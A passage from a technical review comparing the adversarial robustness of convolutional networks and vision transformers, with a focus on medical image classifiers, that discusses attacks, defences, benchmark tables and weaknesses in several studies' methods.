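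They then varied the attack to find where the order changed. With a limit of 8/255 on each pixel in the patch, DeiT-S still scored higher than ResNet-50, at 66.8% to 51.2%. At 128/255, ResNet-50 scored higher, at 24.6% to 14.5%. The number of altered pixels had a similar effect. When the attacker could change only 0.05% of the image's pixels, all within one patch, DeiT-S scored 12 points higher than ResNet-50, but at 0.4% it scored 10 points lower. When the attacker spread the same number of pixels over the whole image, DeiT-S again scored higher, at 6.8% to ResNet-50's 0.4%.

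Patch-Fool is therefore consistent with the early results for faint noise over the whole image, but it shows that they cannot be extended to concentrated changes. The patch is usually visible, so a radiologist might notice it, although Fu and colleagues point out that it can resemble a sensor defect. *Vision Transformers* (Cools, Maathuis and colleagues, 2025) found that realistic patches developed with methods for CNNs also work on ViTs, and that resistance varied strongly with the scale and method of pre-training. The result on pre-training seems to conflict with the earlier finding that it made little difference, but that finding concerned faint noise.

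An attack on the frequency spectrum can reverse the ranking without leaving a visible patch. Kim, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, split an image into the magnitude M of each wave, which is its strength, and the phase φ, which is its position. Their attacked image is

X′ = F⁻¹{ M · δ_mag · exp(j(φ + δ_phase)) } + δ_pixel

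where F⁻¹ turns the waves back into pixels and an optimiser chooses one of the three perturbations δ at a time. Changing only δ_pixel gives a conventional attack. Changing δ_phase shifts the waves slightly, which can alter broad structure without adding much fine noise.

The pixel attack was the most effective against the ResNets, and the phase attack was the most effective against the ViTs and Swin. At strengths where most attacks succeeded, the transformers were at least as robust as the ResNets to the pixel attack but more vulnerable to both spectral attacks. Kim and colleagues also combined the magnitude of one image with the phase of another. ViT-B assigned 33.9% of these mixtures to the class of the image that supplied the phase, compared with 2.0% for ResNet-50. The transformer's reliance on broad structure helps it against fine noise but makes it vulnerable to the phase attack.

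They also offered a geometric reason. As a pixel perturbation grows in a straight line, the features inside ViT-B and Swin-B change direction sharply, so the attack no longer moves them in the intended direction. Under a phase perturbation, the features keep moving in nearly the same direction. This fits the older argument by Goodfellow and colleagues that networks are easy to attack where they behave linearly.

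The reversal held only for stronger attacks. Kim and colleagues measured attack strength by the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is higher for fainter changes. The transformers' disadvantage disappeared above 45 to 50 decibels, which corresponds to an average change of roughly one 8-bit step per pixel. Even the largest main attack budget on the kidney pathology slides keeps the ratio above 56 decibels, well inside the range where transformers did as well as CNNs or better.

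## The view that training and defence matter more than architecture

The comparisons that favoured transformers mostly used networks as released, which had been trained in different ways. On the opposing view, these differences in training explain most of the gap in robustness. A network of any architecture may resist attacks better because it was trained on more varied images or on adversarial examples. Bai and colleagues made this case in 2021 by taking a convolutional network and a transformer of similar size and removing the differences between them step by step.

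### A matched pair of networks

The study compared ResNet-50, which has about 25 million parameters, with DeiT-S, which has about 22 million. Both were trained only on ImageNet for 100 epochs (passes through the training images) and reached almost the same clean accuracy, 76.9% for ResNet-50 and 76.8% for DeiT-S.

Bai and colleagues began by training each network with its usual recipe, so the recipes still differed at this stage. ResNet-50 used stochastic gradient descent with momentum, the traditional rule for updating weights from gradients. DeiT-S used AdamW, which adapts the step size to each weight. It also used three kinds of augmentation, which randomly alters training images to keep the network from simply memorising them. RandAug applies random distortions, such as rotations and colour changes. MixUp blends two images and their labels. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into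 another and combines their labels in proportion to the areas.

Without any defence, ResNet-50 kept 17.8% accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 0.001, and DeiT-S kept 22.1%. Both scored 0% at ε = 4/255. In Shao and colleagues' comparison of ready-made networks, ViT-S/16 led a ResNet-50 variant by 35 points at ε = 0.001. The two comparisons used different networks, so matching may not explain the whole reduction, but a lead of 4.3 points is a much weaker argument for self-attention than a lead of 35. Even the 4.3 points could come from augmentation, which only DeiT-S had.

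### Adversarial training and the corner in ReLU

Bai and colleagues then trained both networks adversarially at 4/255, using one PGD step per update to save computation. ResNet-50 trained without trouble, but DeiT-S collapsed, reaching only about 4% robust accuracy under five-step PGD. They traced the failure to the augmentation, since images distorted and blended before the attack were too hard for the network to learn from. When they phased the augmentation in over the first ten epochs, raising RandAug's distortion strength from 1 to 9, robust accuracy rose to about 44%.

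That is a 40-point change with the same architecture, attack and budget. Anyone who stopped after the first attempt would have concluded that transformers are unsuited to adversarial training.

Training DeiT-S with ResNet-50's recipe, which uses the older optimiser and no strong augmentation, also stabilised it. Its robust accuracy under 100-step PGD was then 31.9%, 8.4 points lower than with its own recipe and almost the same as ResNet-50's 32.3%. Its clean accuracy also fell, to 59.9%. Bai and colleagues blame overfitting and the optimiser, because gradients in attention layers are so uneven that different weights need different step sizes.

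Trained with its own recipe, DeiT-S reached 35.50% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 26.41% for ResNet-50. Bai and colleagues tried to close the gap by applying parts of the transformer's recipe to the CNN. AdamW made ResNet-50's adversarial training collapse, and strong augmentation made it unstable and sometimes made it collapse too. Replacing ReLU with GELU, the activation function that DeiT-S already used, worked.

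| Network | Activation | Clean accuracy | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.77% | 32.26% | 26.41% |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.38% | 40.27% | 35.51% |
| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.50% | 40.32% | 35.50% |

The final difference under AutoAttack is five of the 50,000 test images. Such a close match is partly luck, since the table gives one figure per network and a second training run would probably change it by more than five images. The 9.1-point gain from GELU is much harder to attribute to chance, and it came with slightly better accuracy on clean images.

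A smooth activation helps because adversarial training uses gradients twice, once to build the attack and once to update the weights. The slope of ReLU is 0 for any negative input and 1 for any positive one. If a small perturbation moves a unit's input from −0.01 to +0.01, the unit goes from passing no gradient to passing all of it. The slope of GELU at x is Φ(x) + xφ(x), where Φ is the normal cumulative probability and φ is the normal density. Over the same interval, GELU's slope rises only from 0.492 to 0.508.

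In a deep network these slopes multiply from layer to layer, and an attack can push many units across zero at once. With ReLU, the gradient at the attacked image may therefore point in quite a different direction from the gradient at the original. An attack with one or a few steps then follows a direction that soon becomes inaccurate, so the network trains on weaker examples than the budget allows. The weight updates also become more erratic, because a small change in the image or the weights can change the gradient sharply. Bai and colleagues take from Xie and colleagues the idea that ReLU's corner weakens adversarial training. Their own experiment confirms that GELU helps but does not measure the gradients, so it does not test this explanation.

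### Patches and augmentation

Differences in data augmentation confounded the comparison between architectures under attacks with visible patches. The Texture Patch Attack pastes patches from a texture dictionary onto an image and searches for a combination that causes any wrong label. Bai and colleagues tested networks without adversarial training, allowing four patches that covered at most 10% of the image. Under attack, ResNet-50 had 19.7% accuracy and DeiT-S had 47.7%.

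The transformer's 28-point lead is weaker evidence for its architecture than it looks, because DeiT-S had been trained with CutMix on images containing rectangles pasted in from other images, while ResNet-50 had seen none. Bai and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with every combination of the three augmentations.

| Network | Augmentation | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under patch attack |
|---|---|---|---|
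| ResNet-50 | None | 76.9% | 19.7% |
| ResNet-50 | RandAug | 77.5% | 24.3% |
| ResNet-50 | MixUp | 75.9% | 31.5% |
| ResNet-50 | CutMix | 77.2% | 49.1% |
| ResNet-50 | RandAug and MixUp | 75.7% | 31.7% |
| ResNet-50 | RandAug and CutMix | 76.7% | 52.4% |
| ResNet-50 | MixUp and CutMix | 77.1% | 39.8% |
| ResNet-50 | All three | 76.4% | 48.6% |
| DeiT-S | All three | 76.8% | 47.7% |

CutMix alone put ResNet-50 ahead of DeiT-S. ResNet-50's best result, 52.4%, slightly favours the CNN because it is the best of eight training recipes, while the transformer had only one. When both networks were trained with all three augmentations, ResNet-50 and DeiT-S were about level, at 48.6% and 47.7%. Against ten patches instead of four, the best ResNet-50 kept 34.5% accuracy and DeiT-S kept 28.9%.

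These results apply to patches that do not exploit self-attention. DeiT's standard training recipe includes CutMix, which pastes rectangles from one image into another, yet DeiT-S kept only 6.3% accuracy under Patch-Fool, which targets the patch receiving the most attention. CutMix seems to help against adversarial patches in general, but much less against an attack designed to exploit self-attention.

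### Eighty ways to fine-tune

The adversarial experiments by Bai and colleagues cover one pair of networks trained from scratch. Developers with few images usually fine-tune a pre-trained network, or backbone, by training it further on their own task. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compares 40 backbones with about 5 million to 90 million parameters, including convolutional networks, attention-based networks and hybrids of the two. Some were pre-trained on labelled photographs, some on images without labels or with captions, and five had already gone through adversarial training on ImageNet.

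The study fine-tuned each backbone with two losses. Classic adversarial training minimises the cross-entropy on the attacked image x′, as described earlier. TRADES minimises

L(θ, x, y) + β · KL( f(x) ‖ f(x′) )

where f(x) is the network's set of class probabilities and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another. The first term asks for the right label on the clean image. The second penalises any change in the prediction under attack, and β, which the study set to 1, controls the balance. Both losses used a ten-step attack with an L∞ budget of 4/255.

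The study also used three training protocols. Two updated all the weights, one for 50 epochs and the other for 5. The third, linear probing, froze the backbone and trained only the final layer for 50 epochs. Each of the six tasks had only 1,020 to 6,922 training images. Five tasks used photographs, of aircraft, cars, flowers, pets and mixed objects respectively, and the sixth used satellite images. With 40 backbones, two losses, three protocols and six tasks, the study trained 1,440 classifiers.

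It tested each on clean images, on ordinary corruptions such as blur and noise, and on attacks under the L∞, L2 and L1 norms (L1 is the sum of the absolute changes). Only the L∞ attack resembled the training, so the tests also measured whether protection carried over to other perturbations. To rank the 80 combinations of backbone and loss within a protocol, the study gave each a point for every other combination it beat on each of the 30 pairings of task and perturbation. The table shows some results for the 50-epoch protocol. The last column is the mean accuracy over the 30 pairings, calculated from the study's summed scores.

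| Rank | Backbone | Type | Pre-training | Loss | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ConvNeXt-B | Convolutional | ImageNet-22k labels | TRADES | 66.0% |
| 2 | CoAtNet-2 | Hybrid | ImageNet-12k, then 1k labels | TRADES | 62.5% |
| 4 | ConvNeXt-B | Convolutional | Captioned web images | TRADES | 64.7% |
| 6 | EVA02-B | Attention | ImageNet-22k without labels | TRADES | 58.7% |
| 8 | Swin-B | Attention | ImageNet-22k, then 1k labels | TRADES | 60.2% |
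| 35 | ViT-B | Attention | ImageNet-1k labels | TRADES | 41.7% |
| 64 | ResNet-50 | Convolutional | ImageNet-1k labels | Classic | 26.3% |
| 80 | EfficientNet-B0 | Convolutional | ImageNet-1k labels | TRADES | 11.6% |

Convolutional networks ranked both first and last, so whether a network is convolutional predicts little about its robustness by itself. However, the best combination of network and defence on each of the six tasks used a convolutional network. Among large networks, convolutional and hybrid designs scored higher on average than attention-based ones. Among the smallest networks, hybrids scored highest, and one of them, CoaT-Tiny, ranked joint 18th when trained with TRADES.

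Pre-training had a large effect even when the architecture and loss were fixed. ConvNeXt-B with TRADES ranged from 48.8% to 66.0% depending on its pre-training. Adversarial pre-training did not always give the best results. After 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, the best adversarially pre-trained backbone ranked only ninth. But after 5 epochs, adversarially pre-trained CNNs took the first four places, and in linear probing adversarially pre-trained backbones took the first eight, led by a DeiT-S. These two protocols needed less compute but gave much weaker classifiers, with best mean accuracies of 25.8% and 30.4%, less than half that of the best fully fine-tuned network.

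The choice of loss also affected accuracy. For ConvNeXt-B with ImageNet-22k pre-training, switching from classic adversarial training to TRADES raised the mean accuracy from 53.3% to 66.0%. On average, TRADES helped convolutional and hybrid networks but made no difference for attention-based ones. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* also suggests that an adversarially pre-trained backbone does better if fine-tuning uses a different loss from pre-training. But all five of these backbones were pre-trained with classic adversarial training, so using a different loss always meant using TRADES, which was already the better loss overall.

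The same study includes the pair that Bai and colleagues had compared, and here the winner depends on the training. These are the ranks and mean accuracies after 50 epochs of full fine-tuning:

| Pre-training | Loss | ResNet-50 | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Classic | 64th, 26.3% | 51st, 28.0% |
| Ordinary | TRADES | 65th, 29.6% | 75th, 22.9% |
| Adversarial | Classic | 36th, 39.3% | 37th, 37.2% |
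| Adversarial | TRADES | 45th, 32.8% | 25th, 44.0% |

Each network does better in two of the rows, so a researcher who had run only one row could have reported an advantage for either architecture, depending on the row. The comparison is less even in the rows with adversarial pre-training, because the two starting networks came from different projects.

Other comparisons in the study fit the training view less well. With ImageNet-22k labels and TRADES, ConvNeXt-B reached 66.0% and the similarly sized ViT-B reached 30.7%. With ImageNet-1k labels, the figures were 54.7% and 41.7%. Differences in how teams pre-trained their public weights may explain some of these gaps, but at 35 and 13 points they are too large to dismiss. If the gaps come from the architecture, they favour the convolutional network, the reverse of what the early comparisons on photographs suggested.

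The ranking is a limited guide for hospitals. None of the six tasks is medical, and none of the 40 backbones is a VGG. The study gave each combination the same computing budget for tuning, so large networks got fewer trials, although they still did best. According to its appendix, the study also cycled through the available attacks from one test image to the next. Each image was therefore tested against only one attack instead of AutoAttack's full set, so these accuracies are probably higher than a standard test would give.

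### What the leading networks use

Public rankings offer another check, because they collect many teams' best results with each kind of network. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) tests published defences with AutoAttack and accepts lower figures when someone finds a stronger attack. It normally includes only networks that give useful gradients, involve no randomness and run no optimisation when classifying an image, so it mainly compares trained networks and leaves out most purification methods.

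In their table of downloadable ImageNet models, the top three at an L∞ budget of 4/255 all use Swin-L, the large version of the Swin transformer. The first has 59.68% robust accuracy and 78.62% clean accuracy. It uses MIMIR, a method built on masked image modelling, in which a network learns to fill in hidden parts of images. The second, from a 2023 benchmarking study, has 59.56% robust accuracy, and the third, which has a correction applied to its features after training, has 58.92%. A mixture of ConvNeXtV2-L and Swin-L is fourth with 58.50%, and the best single CNN, a ConvNeXt-L, is fifth with 58.48%.

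These are the leaders among models published up to 2024, and newer models may have surpassed them. An August 2025 record in Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, lists the last change to the project's code as March 2025. The full leaderboard also includes some models that are not available for download.

The second-placed Swin-L and the ConvNeXt-L come from the same 2023 study, so they are easier to compare than most pairs in the table. The transformer, Swin-L, leads by 1.1 points. Among the base-sized models from that study, Swin-B leads ConvNeXt-B by 0.3 points, with 56.16% against 55.82%. Singh, Croce and Hein designed a single adversarial training scheme to work across architectures, and the CNN scored higher in their entries, with 56.14% for ConvNeXt-B and 54.66% for ViT-B. Both of those models had modified first layers.

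Differences between training methods are much larger. A Swin-B from 2022 has a robust accuracy of 38.30%, almost 18 points below the Swin-B from the 2023 study, although their clean accuracies are only 1.5 points apart. The same is true of CNNs on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. At a budget of 8/255, the robust accuracy of WideResNet-70-16 rose from 57.14% in a 2020 entry to 70.69% in a 2023 entry from a paper on using diffusion models to improve adversarial training. Convolutional networks hold the top places on CIFAR-10, and the best transformer has 57.58%.

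The table is less useful for judging older designs. Its three adversarially trained ResNet-50s date from 2019 and 2020 and score between 26.24% and 34.96%. Nobody has entered a ResNet-50 trained with the methods of 2023 or 2024, so the gap between its scores and Swin-L's reflects differences in size, design and age. The ImageNet table has no VGG either.

### Where training ends and architecture begins

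Training explains much less about how networks handle unusual images that have not been attacked. Bai and colleagues tested their matched pair on ImageNet-A, a set of naturally difficult photographs, where DeiT-S scored 12.2% and ResNet-50 scored 3.2%. The best of their 100-epoch training recipes raised ResNet-50 only to 6.3%, and training it to imitate DeiT-S's predictions raised it only to 5.2%. DeiT-S still scored 10.9% when trained to imitate ResNet-50. Training for 300 epochs helped both networks, but a gap remained, with DeiT-S at 19.2% and ResNet-50 at 8.8%. The transformer also kept its lead on corrupted and restyled images. Architecture may therefore matter for a scanner that produces blurred images, even if it makes little difference to adversarial robustness.

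The central result on adversarial attacks also has a problem. Bai and colleagues describe GELU as part of the transformer's training recipe, but an activation function is part of the network itself, both before and after training. The parts of the recipe that clearly concern training, the optimiser and the augmentation, did not help ResNet-50's adversarial training. On a broad definition of architecture, the 9.1 points gained from GELU are an architectural effect, and the experiment supports the view it was meant to challenge, that architecture matters for robustness.

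A narrower definition of architecture covers only how a network moves information across the image, by convolution or by self-attention. Under this definition, the experiment is strong evidence against the architectural view, because a convolutional network with GELU was as robust as the transformer. The same results can therefore support different conclusions, depending on the definition. Researchers can also disagree about how to classify a network under the narrower definition. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* lists EdgeNeXt, a small network that combines convolution and attention, as convolutional in its overview and as a hybrid in its rankings.

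The benefit of adversarial training does not depend on how architecture is defined. At 4/255, it raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 with ReLU from 0% to 26.41% under AutoAttack, nearly three times the further gain from replacing ReLU with GELU. On the kidney slides, an adversarially trained ResNet outperformed an undefended ViT at every attack budget. The definition matters more when both networks have the same defence. If a ViT-B/16 outperforms a VGG-16 after adversarial training, the lead could come from self-attention or GELU, and telling them apart would require training the VGG-16 again with a smooth activation.

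## The view that each architecture needs its own defence

On the third view, developers should choose the network and the defence together, because a defence can help one network much more than another. If a defence adds 30 points of robust accuracy to one network and 5 to another, choosing the two separately can miss the best combination. People who credit either the architecture or the defence can treat the two as separate choices. If adversarial training added 20 points to every network, for example, a developer could combine the best network with the best defence without testing the pair.

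The argument for this view is that each defence depends on something that differs between VGG, ResNet and the vision transformer. Adversarial training depends on useful gradients, a blurring filter depends on the attack being in the fine detail, and some defences need a component that only certain networks have. Two results described earlier fit this view. Strong augmentation made adversarial training unstable for ResNet-50, but training was stable for DeiT-S once the augmentation was phased in. The benefit of TRADES also varied with the type of network.

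These results suggest that the benefit of a defence depends on the network. A hospital could choose a defence from a table of architectures only if the best defence could be predicted from the architecture, which is a stronger claim.

### One defence on three skin classifiers

*Exploring Adversarial Watermarking in Transformer-Based Models* gives a striking medical example, using photographs of atopic dermatitis, eczema, herpes, nevus (moles) and melanoma. The "watermark" is an ordinary PGD perturbation, and the defence is adversarial training. The last column of the table, calculated from the published accuracies, shows how much of the accuracy lost to the attack returned after training.

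| Network | Clean | Under PGD | Under PGD, after adversarial training | Gain | Share of loss regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 94.4% | 27.6% | 90.0% | 62.4 points | 93% |
| ResNet-50 | 94.2% | 70.0% | 81.6% | 11.6 points | 48% |
| VGG16 | 84.0% | 54.4% | 82.6% | 28.2 points | 95% |

With the defence, ViT went from last to first and gained more than five times as many points as ResNet-50. Taken at face value, this is a large interaction between architecture and defence. A hospital comparing undefended networks would have rejected the one that did best with the defence.

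However, the paper gives no perturbation budget, step size or number of steps, so readers cannot compare its results with other studies or judge how strong the attack was. ResNet-50's 70.0% is high for a white-box attack, since both ResNet-50 and DeiT-S fell to 0% on ImageNet at 4/255. The budget may have been very small, or the attack may not have targeted ResNet-50. The paper's stated aim was to generate adversarial examples for ViTs and see whether they transferred to CNNs. If the CNNs were tested on adversarial images generated for the ViT, they faced a much weaker attack than the ViT did, and the middle column cannot be used to rank the three networks.

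The paper also does not report whether PGD was run again on the retrained networks. PGD uses a network's gradients to create adversarial examples, and retraining changes those gradients. If the test reused the old images, the 90.0% shows only that the retrained ViT can classify images that fooled the original. A new attack might find other weaknesses, so the true robust accuracy could be far lower. The paper describes the ViT as generalising across "previously misclassified perturbations", which would fit a test on the old images but does not confirm it.

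A smaller gap is that the paper doesn't report the retrained networks' accuracy on clean images, so readers can't tell how much the defence lowers it. All nine accuracies it does report are multiples of 0.2%, which would fit a test set of 500 images. If the test set is that size, VGG16 classified five more images correctly than ResNet-50 after training.

Even if the numbers are sound, they do not show a split between CNNs and transformers. VGG16, a CNN, regained almost the same share of its loss as ViT did, while ResNet-50, also a CNN, regained about half.

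### Six filters on three photograph classifiers

Preprocessing allows a cleaner comparison of architectures than adversarial training, because it doesn't change the weights or need a training recipe. In *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems*, Mukta, Sanjida and colleagues (2026) put six preprocessing filters in front of ResNet50, MobileNetV2 and EfficientNetB0, all trained on ImageNet. MobileNetV2 and EfficientNetB0 are small networks for devices with little computing power, including some medical screening tools. They reduce computation with depthwise-separable convolution, which applies a separate filter to each feature map and then mixes the maps with 1×1 filters. An ordinary 3×3 layer that turns 64 maps into 128 has 73,728 weights, while the separable version has 8,768.

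The test used 500 photographs that all three networks classified correctly. The only attack was white-box FGSM, by an attacker who did not know about the filters. At the smallest budget, it fooled ResNet50 on 94.2% of the images, MobileNetV2 on 90.8% and EfficientNetB0 on 100%. That budget was nominally 0.001 on a pixel scale from −1 to 1, which is 0.0005 on a scale from 0 to 1. These are the defence success rates at that budget:

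| Filter | ResNet50 | MobileNetV2 | EfficientNetB0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding to 4 bits per colour value | 52.2% | 16.3% | 0.2% |
| Gaussian blur, then JPEG | 31.2% | 26.0% | 0.0% |
| Gaussian blur (σ = 2) | 29.1% | 17.6% | 0.4% |
| Median filter (5×5) | 22.1% | 13.2% | 0.0% |
| JPEG (quality 50) | 22.1% | 18.3% | 0.6% |
| Shrinking to half size and enlarging | 15.7% | 5.5% | 0.4% |

The paper's formula divides by all the images, but the percentages match counts over only the images on which the attack had fooled the model. ResNet50's 52.2%, for example, is 246 of 471. The percentages therefore measure how often a filter undid a successful attack, not robust accuracy.

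At nominal budgets of 0.01 and above, each filter repaired less than 9% of the attacks on MobileNetV2. On EfficientNetB0, each repaired at most 0.6% at any budget. Mukta and colleagues also varied the blur strength from σ = 0.1 to 5. The blur's success rate peaked near σ = 2 on ResNet50 but stayed flat and below 9% on MobileNetV2. They conclude that the filters failed because of the architecture rather than poor settings.

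The best filter also differed between the two networks. Rounding to 4 bits worked best for ResNet50 but ranked fourth for MobileNetV2, where blur followed by JPEG came first. However, rounding to 5 bits repaired 25.6% of the attacks on MobileNetV2, only two images fewer than the best filter. The networks may therefore need different settings of the same filter more than different kinds of filter.

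EfficientNetB0's results probably reflect a fault in the experiment. Its peak signal-to-noise ratio was 4.56 decibels at every budget, which means the compared images typically differed by 59% of the full pixel range. Mukta and colleagues attribute this figure to the way the network scales its input internally and exclude it from their image-quality analysis, but they keep the success rates. If the attacked images reached the network on the wrong scale, that would also explain why a tiny attack always succeeded and why no filter could undo it. A change of 0.0005 is about an eighth of an 8-bit step and should hardly survive JPEG compression at quality 50, yet with that compression EfficientNetB0 was correct on 80.4% of clean images and only 0.6% of attacked ones.

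That leaves the comparison between ResNet50 and MobileNetV2. The difference between them is real, but it is a narrow basis for a rule about depthwise-separable networks. Mukta and colleagues suggest that ResNet50 recovers better because its skip connections carry coarse information past the damage. But MobileNetV2 also has skip connections, and it is a smaller network, with 3.4 million parameters to ResNet50's 25.6 million. To rule out an explanation based on gradients, Mukta and colleagues report that attacks transferred between the two networks 100% of the time at every budget. Direct attacks succeeded less often than that, so the transfer result needs checking before it can rule anything out.

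They also propose using the filters to detect attacks, by classifying each image before and after filtering and rejecting it if the two outputs differ by more than a threshold. As evidence, they report that filtering changes many of EfficientNetB0's predictions on clean images but corrects almost none of its predictions on attacked images. The rule could therefore reject clean images more often than attacked ones. They did not measure its error rates.

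### Classifiers inside the transformer

Other researchers design a defence for one particular architecture. A S, Chaturvedi and Shafique (2024), in *S-E Pipeline*, proposed several preprocessing steps to make a ViT learn from the critical features of medical images. Almalik, Yaqub and Nandakumar (2022), in *Self-Ensembling Vision Transformer (SEViT) for Robust Medical Image Classification*, used the transformer's internal layers instead. They found that attacks changed the patch vectors little in the early blocks and much more in the last ones.

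SEViT keeps the ViT's usual classifier, which uses only the final class token, and adds a classifier after each of the first five blocks, trained on that block's patch vectors. The six classifiers then vote, so if an attack changes only the final classifier's prediction, the five early ones outvote it.

Almalik and colleagues tested SEViT on 7,000 chest X-rays, labelled normal or tuberculosis, and on 3,662 photographs of the retina, labelled normal or diabetic retinopathy. They used 80% of each set for training and 10% of the X-rays for testing. On the retina images, PGD at ε = 0.01 reduced the plain ViT's accuracy from 97.6% to 0%, while SEViT still scored 77.4%. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, the plain ViT scored 9.0% and SEViT 78.3%. But on retina images that had not been attacked, SEViT scored 85.6%, 12 points below the plain ViT. On clean X-rays, it was less than 2 points below.

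The attacker in these tests had full knowledge of the ViT but did not know about the added classifiers, so the attack never targeted five of the six classifiers that vote. The small changes in the early blocks are therefore weak evidence that those blocks are hard to attack, because the attack was not designed to change them. An attacker who knew about SEViT could include all six classifiers in the loss. Almalik and colleagues left that test to future work and suggested voting with a random selection of the early classifiers to make such an attack harder.

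They also used disagreement among the classifiers to detect attacks. For each pair, they computed the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities, then took the square root of the sum of the squared divergences. A high value marks an image as suspicious. Among attacks that had fooled the ViT, the average AUROC was 0.93 for PGD, two of its variants and Carlini-Wagner, but 0.76 for FGSM on the retina images. In these tests too, the attacker was assumed not to know about the added classifiers.

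In *SEDA*, Imam, Almakky and colleagues (2023) extended the method for the X-ray task. They replaced the added classifiers with small convolutional ones and trained these on clean and attacked images. They then distilled the whole ensemble into a single network by training it on the ensemble's probabilities. The table gives their accuracies at ε = 0.03, or about 7.7/255. AutoPGD is the self-adjusting form of PGD used in AutoAttack, and the SEViT in the table has three added classifiers.

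| Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD | AutoPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ViT | 96.4% | 55.7% | 32.6% | 23.8% |
| SEViT | 95.4% | 84.6% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| Plain ViT distilled into a small CNN | 94.7% | 84.6% | 86.7% | 90.9% |
| SEDA | 94.9% | 89.9% | 90.9% | 92.5% |

SEDA was designed to defend transformers, but the network it produces is a CNN with five convolutional layers, which replaces the transformer. This CNN is about 70 times smaller than SEViT, whose three added classifiers have 1.9 billion parameters in total.

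The third row shows that distilling the plain ViT, with no ensemble or adversarial training, raised its mean accuracy under the three attacks from 37.4% to 87.4%. SEDA's other steps together added 3.7 points. Carlini and Wagner had already defeated distillation as a defence in 2016, so a 50-point gain from distillation alone is suspicious.

A likely explanation is that the adversarial images were generated against the original ViT, so the small CNN only had to resist transferred attacks. Imam and colleagues do not say that they attacked the distilled network directly. AutoPGD did the most damage to the ViT and the least to SEDA, which also suggests transfer, because a direct attack should usually do more damage as its search improves. Their results therefore probably show how well ViT attacks transfer to a small CNN, and provide little evidence about SEDA's white-box robustness.

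Neither study tested SEViT's approach on a CNN, although a developer could also attach extra classifiers to a ResNet's early layers and combine their predictions by voting. SEViT suits the vision transformer's structure, but these experiments don't show that it works better there than a similar design would on other architectures.

### Two sets of normalisation layers

Dual batch normalisation is a defence for CNNs that contain batch normalisation, such as ResNet, so it does not fit the standard VGG-16 or a vision transformer. Batch normalisation changes each feature x to

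γ · (x − μ) / σ + β

where μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation over the current batch, and γ and β are learned. In adversarial training on a mixture of clean and attacked images, the two kinds of image can have different means and spreads. Dual batch normalisation gives each kind its own normalisation layers, while all the convolutional filters are shared.

Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2020), in *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, applied this to ResNet-50 on chest X-rays, knee MRI and lung CT. They trained with ten-step PGD at ε = 0.005, or about 1.3/255. Ordinary adversarial training lowered clean AUROC on the small MRI and CT datasets, and dual normalisation removed the loss. On CT, the AUROC was 0.955 with dual normalisation and 0.952 without adversarial training.

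The X-ray results are less certain. Han and colleagues found no significant difference from the ordinary network, but they tested on 202 X-rays and required p < 0.001. AUROC rose from 0.798 to 0.853 for an enlarged heart and fell from 0.865 to 0.791 for a collapsed lung. A test this small could easily miss a clinically important loss. Six radiologists also rated maps of the pixels that most influenced each prediction, on a scale from 0 to 5. The X-ray maps averaged 0.57 for the ordinary network, 2.20 after ordinary adversarial training and 2.69 with dual normalisation.

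When the network is in use, each incoming image has to be sent through a particular set of normalisation layers, and Han and colleagues do not say which set they used for their accuracy figures. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) show how much this choice matters in *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*. They trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and tested it with each set of layers. The last row is for a separate network with one shared set.

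| Normalisation layers used in the test | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers for clean images | 94.91% | 0.32% | 0.10% |
| Layers for attacked images | 82.77% | 51.33% | 46.19% |
| One shared set | 88.06% | 49.75% | 7.03% |

High clean accuracy and high robustness came from different settings of the same network. To get both, the system would have to detect whether an image had been attacked before classifying it. If Han and colleagues measured clean AUROC with the layers for clean images, their network may have had little protection in that setting. On the kidney slides, dual normalisation improved neither robustness nor clean AUROC. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues measured a clean AUROC of 0.946 with it and 0.954 with ordinary adversarial training.

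Zhang and colleagues also tested the parts of the method separately. With separate γ and β but a shared mean and spread, the network still reached 44.63% under AutoAttack. Separating only the mean and spread worked nearly as well at 8/255, but at 16/255 it gave 10.64%, against 23.14% for full dual normalisation. They conclude that the network mainly needs some separate parameters for clean accuracy and for robustness. They say a second linear layer or small adapter modules can serve the same purpose. If they are right, the defence is less tied to CNNs with batch normalisation than it appears.

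### What theory says about transformers

A theory could support this view by showing that adversarial training affects self-attention differently from convolution. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) take a step towards such a theory in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, where they study when an adversarially trained transformer can fit its training data almost perfectly and still resist attacks on new data.

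Their model is far simpler than ViT-B/16, with one self-attention layer followed by a fixed linear layer. Each image consists of a few patches. One patch holds the signal, which is a vector μ₊ or μ₋ depending on the class. The two vectors have the same length ‖μ‖ and are at right angles to each other. The other patches contain only random noise, at right angles to both signals. The attacker can change each patch by up to τ in L2 distance.

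The outcome depends on how τ compares with ‖μ‖. When τ is below roughly ‖μ‖ / log d_h, where d_h is the width of the attention layer, training proceeds much as it would without attacks, and attention learns to favour the signal patch. When τ is larger but still below about ‖μ‖, the perturbations prevent attention from learning this preference, so every patch keeps nearly equal weight and the transformer behaves like a linear model. It can still become robust, but it needs a stronger signal or more data, and training takes longer by a factor equal to the number of patches. Once τ reaches ‖μ‖, every classifier has a robust error of at least 25%, because the attacker can make the signal patches of the two classes identical.

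In both of the cases where training works, the robust error on new images is at most

exp( −C · d · SNR² · (1 − τ/‖μ‖)² )

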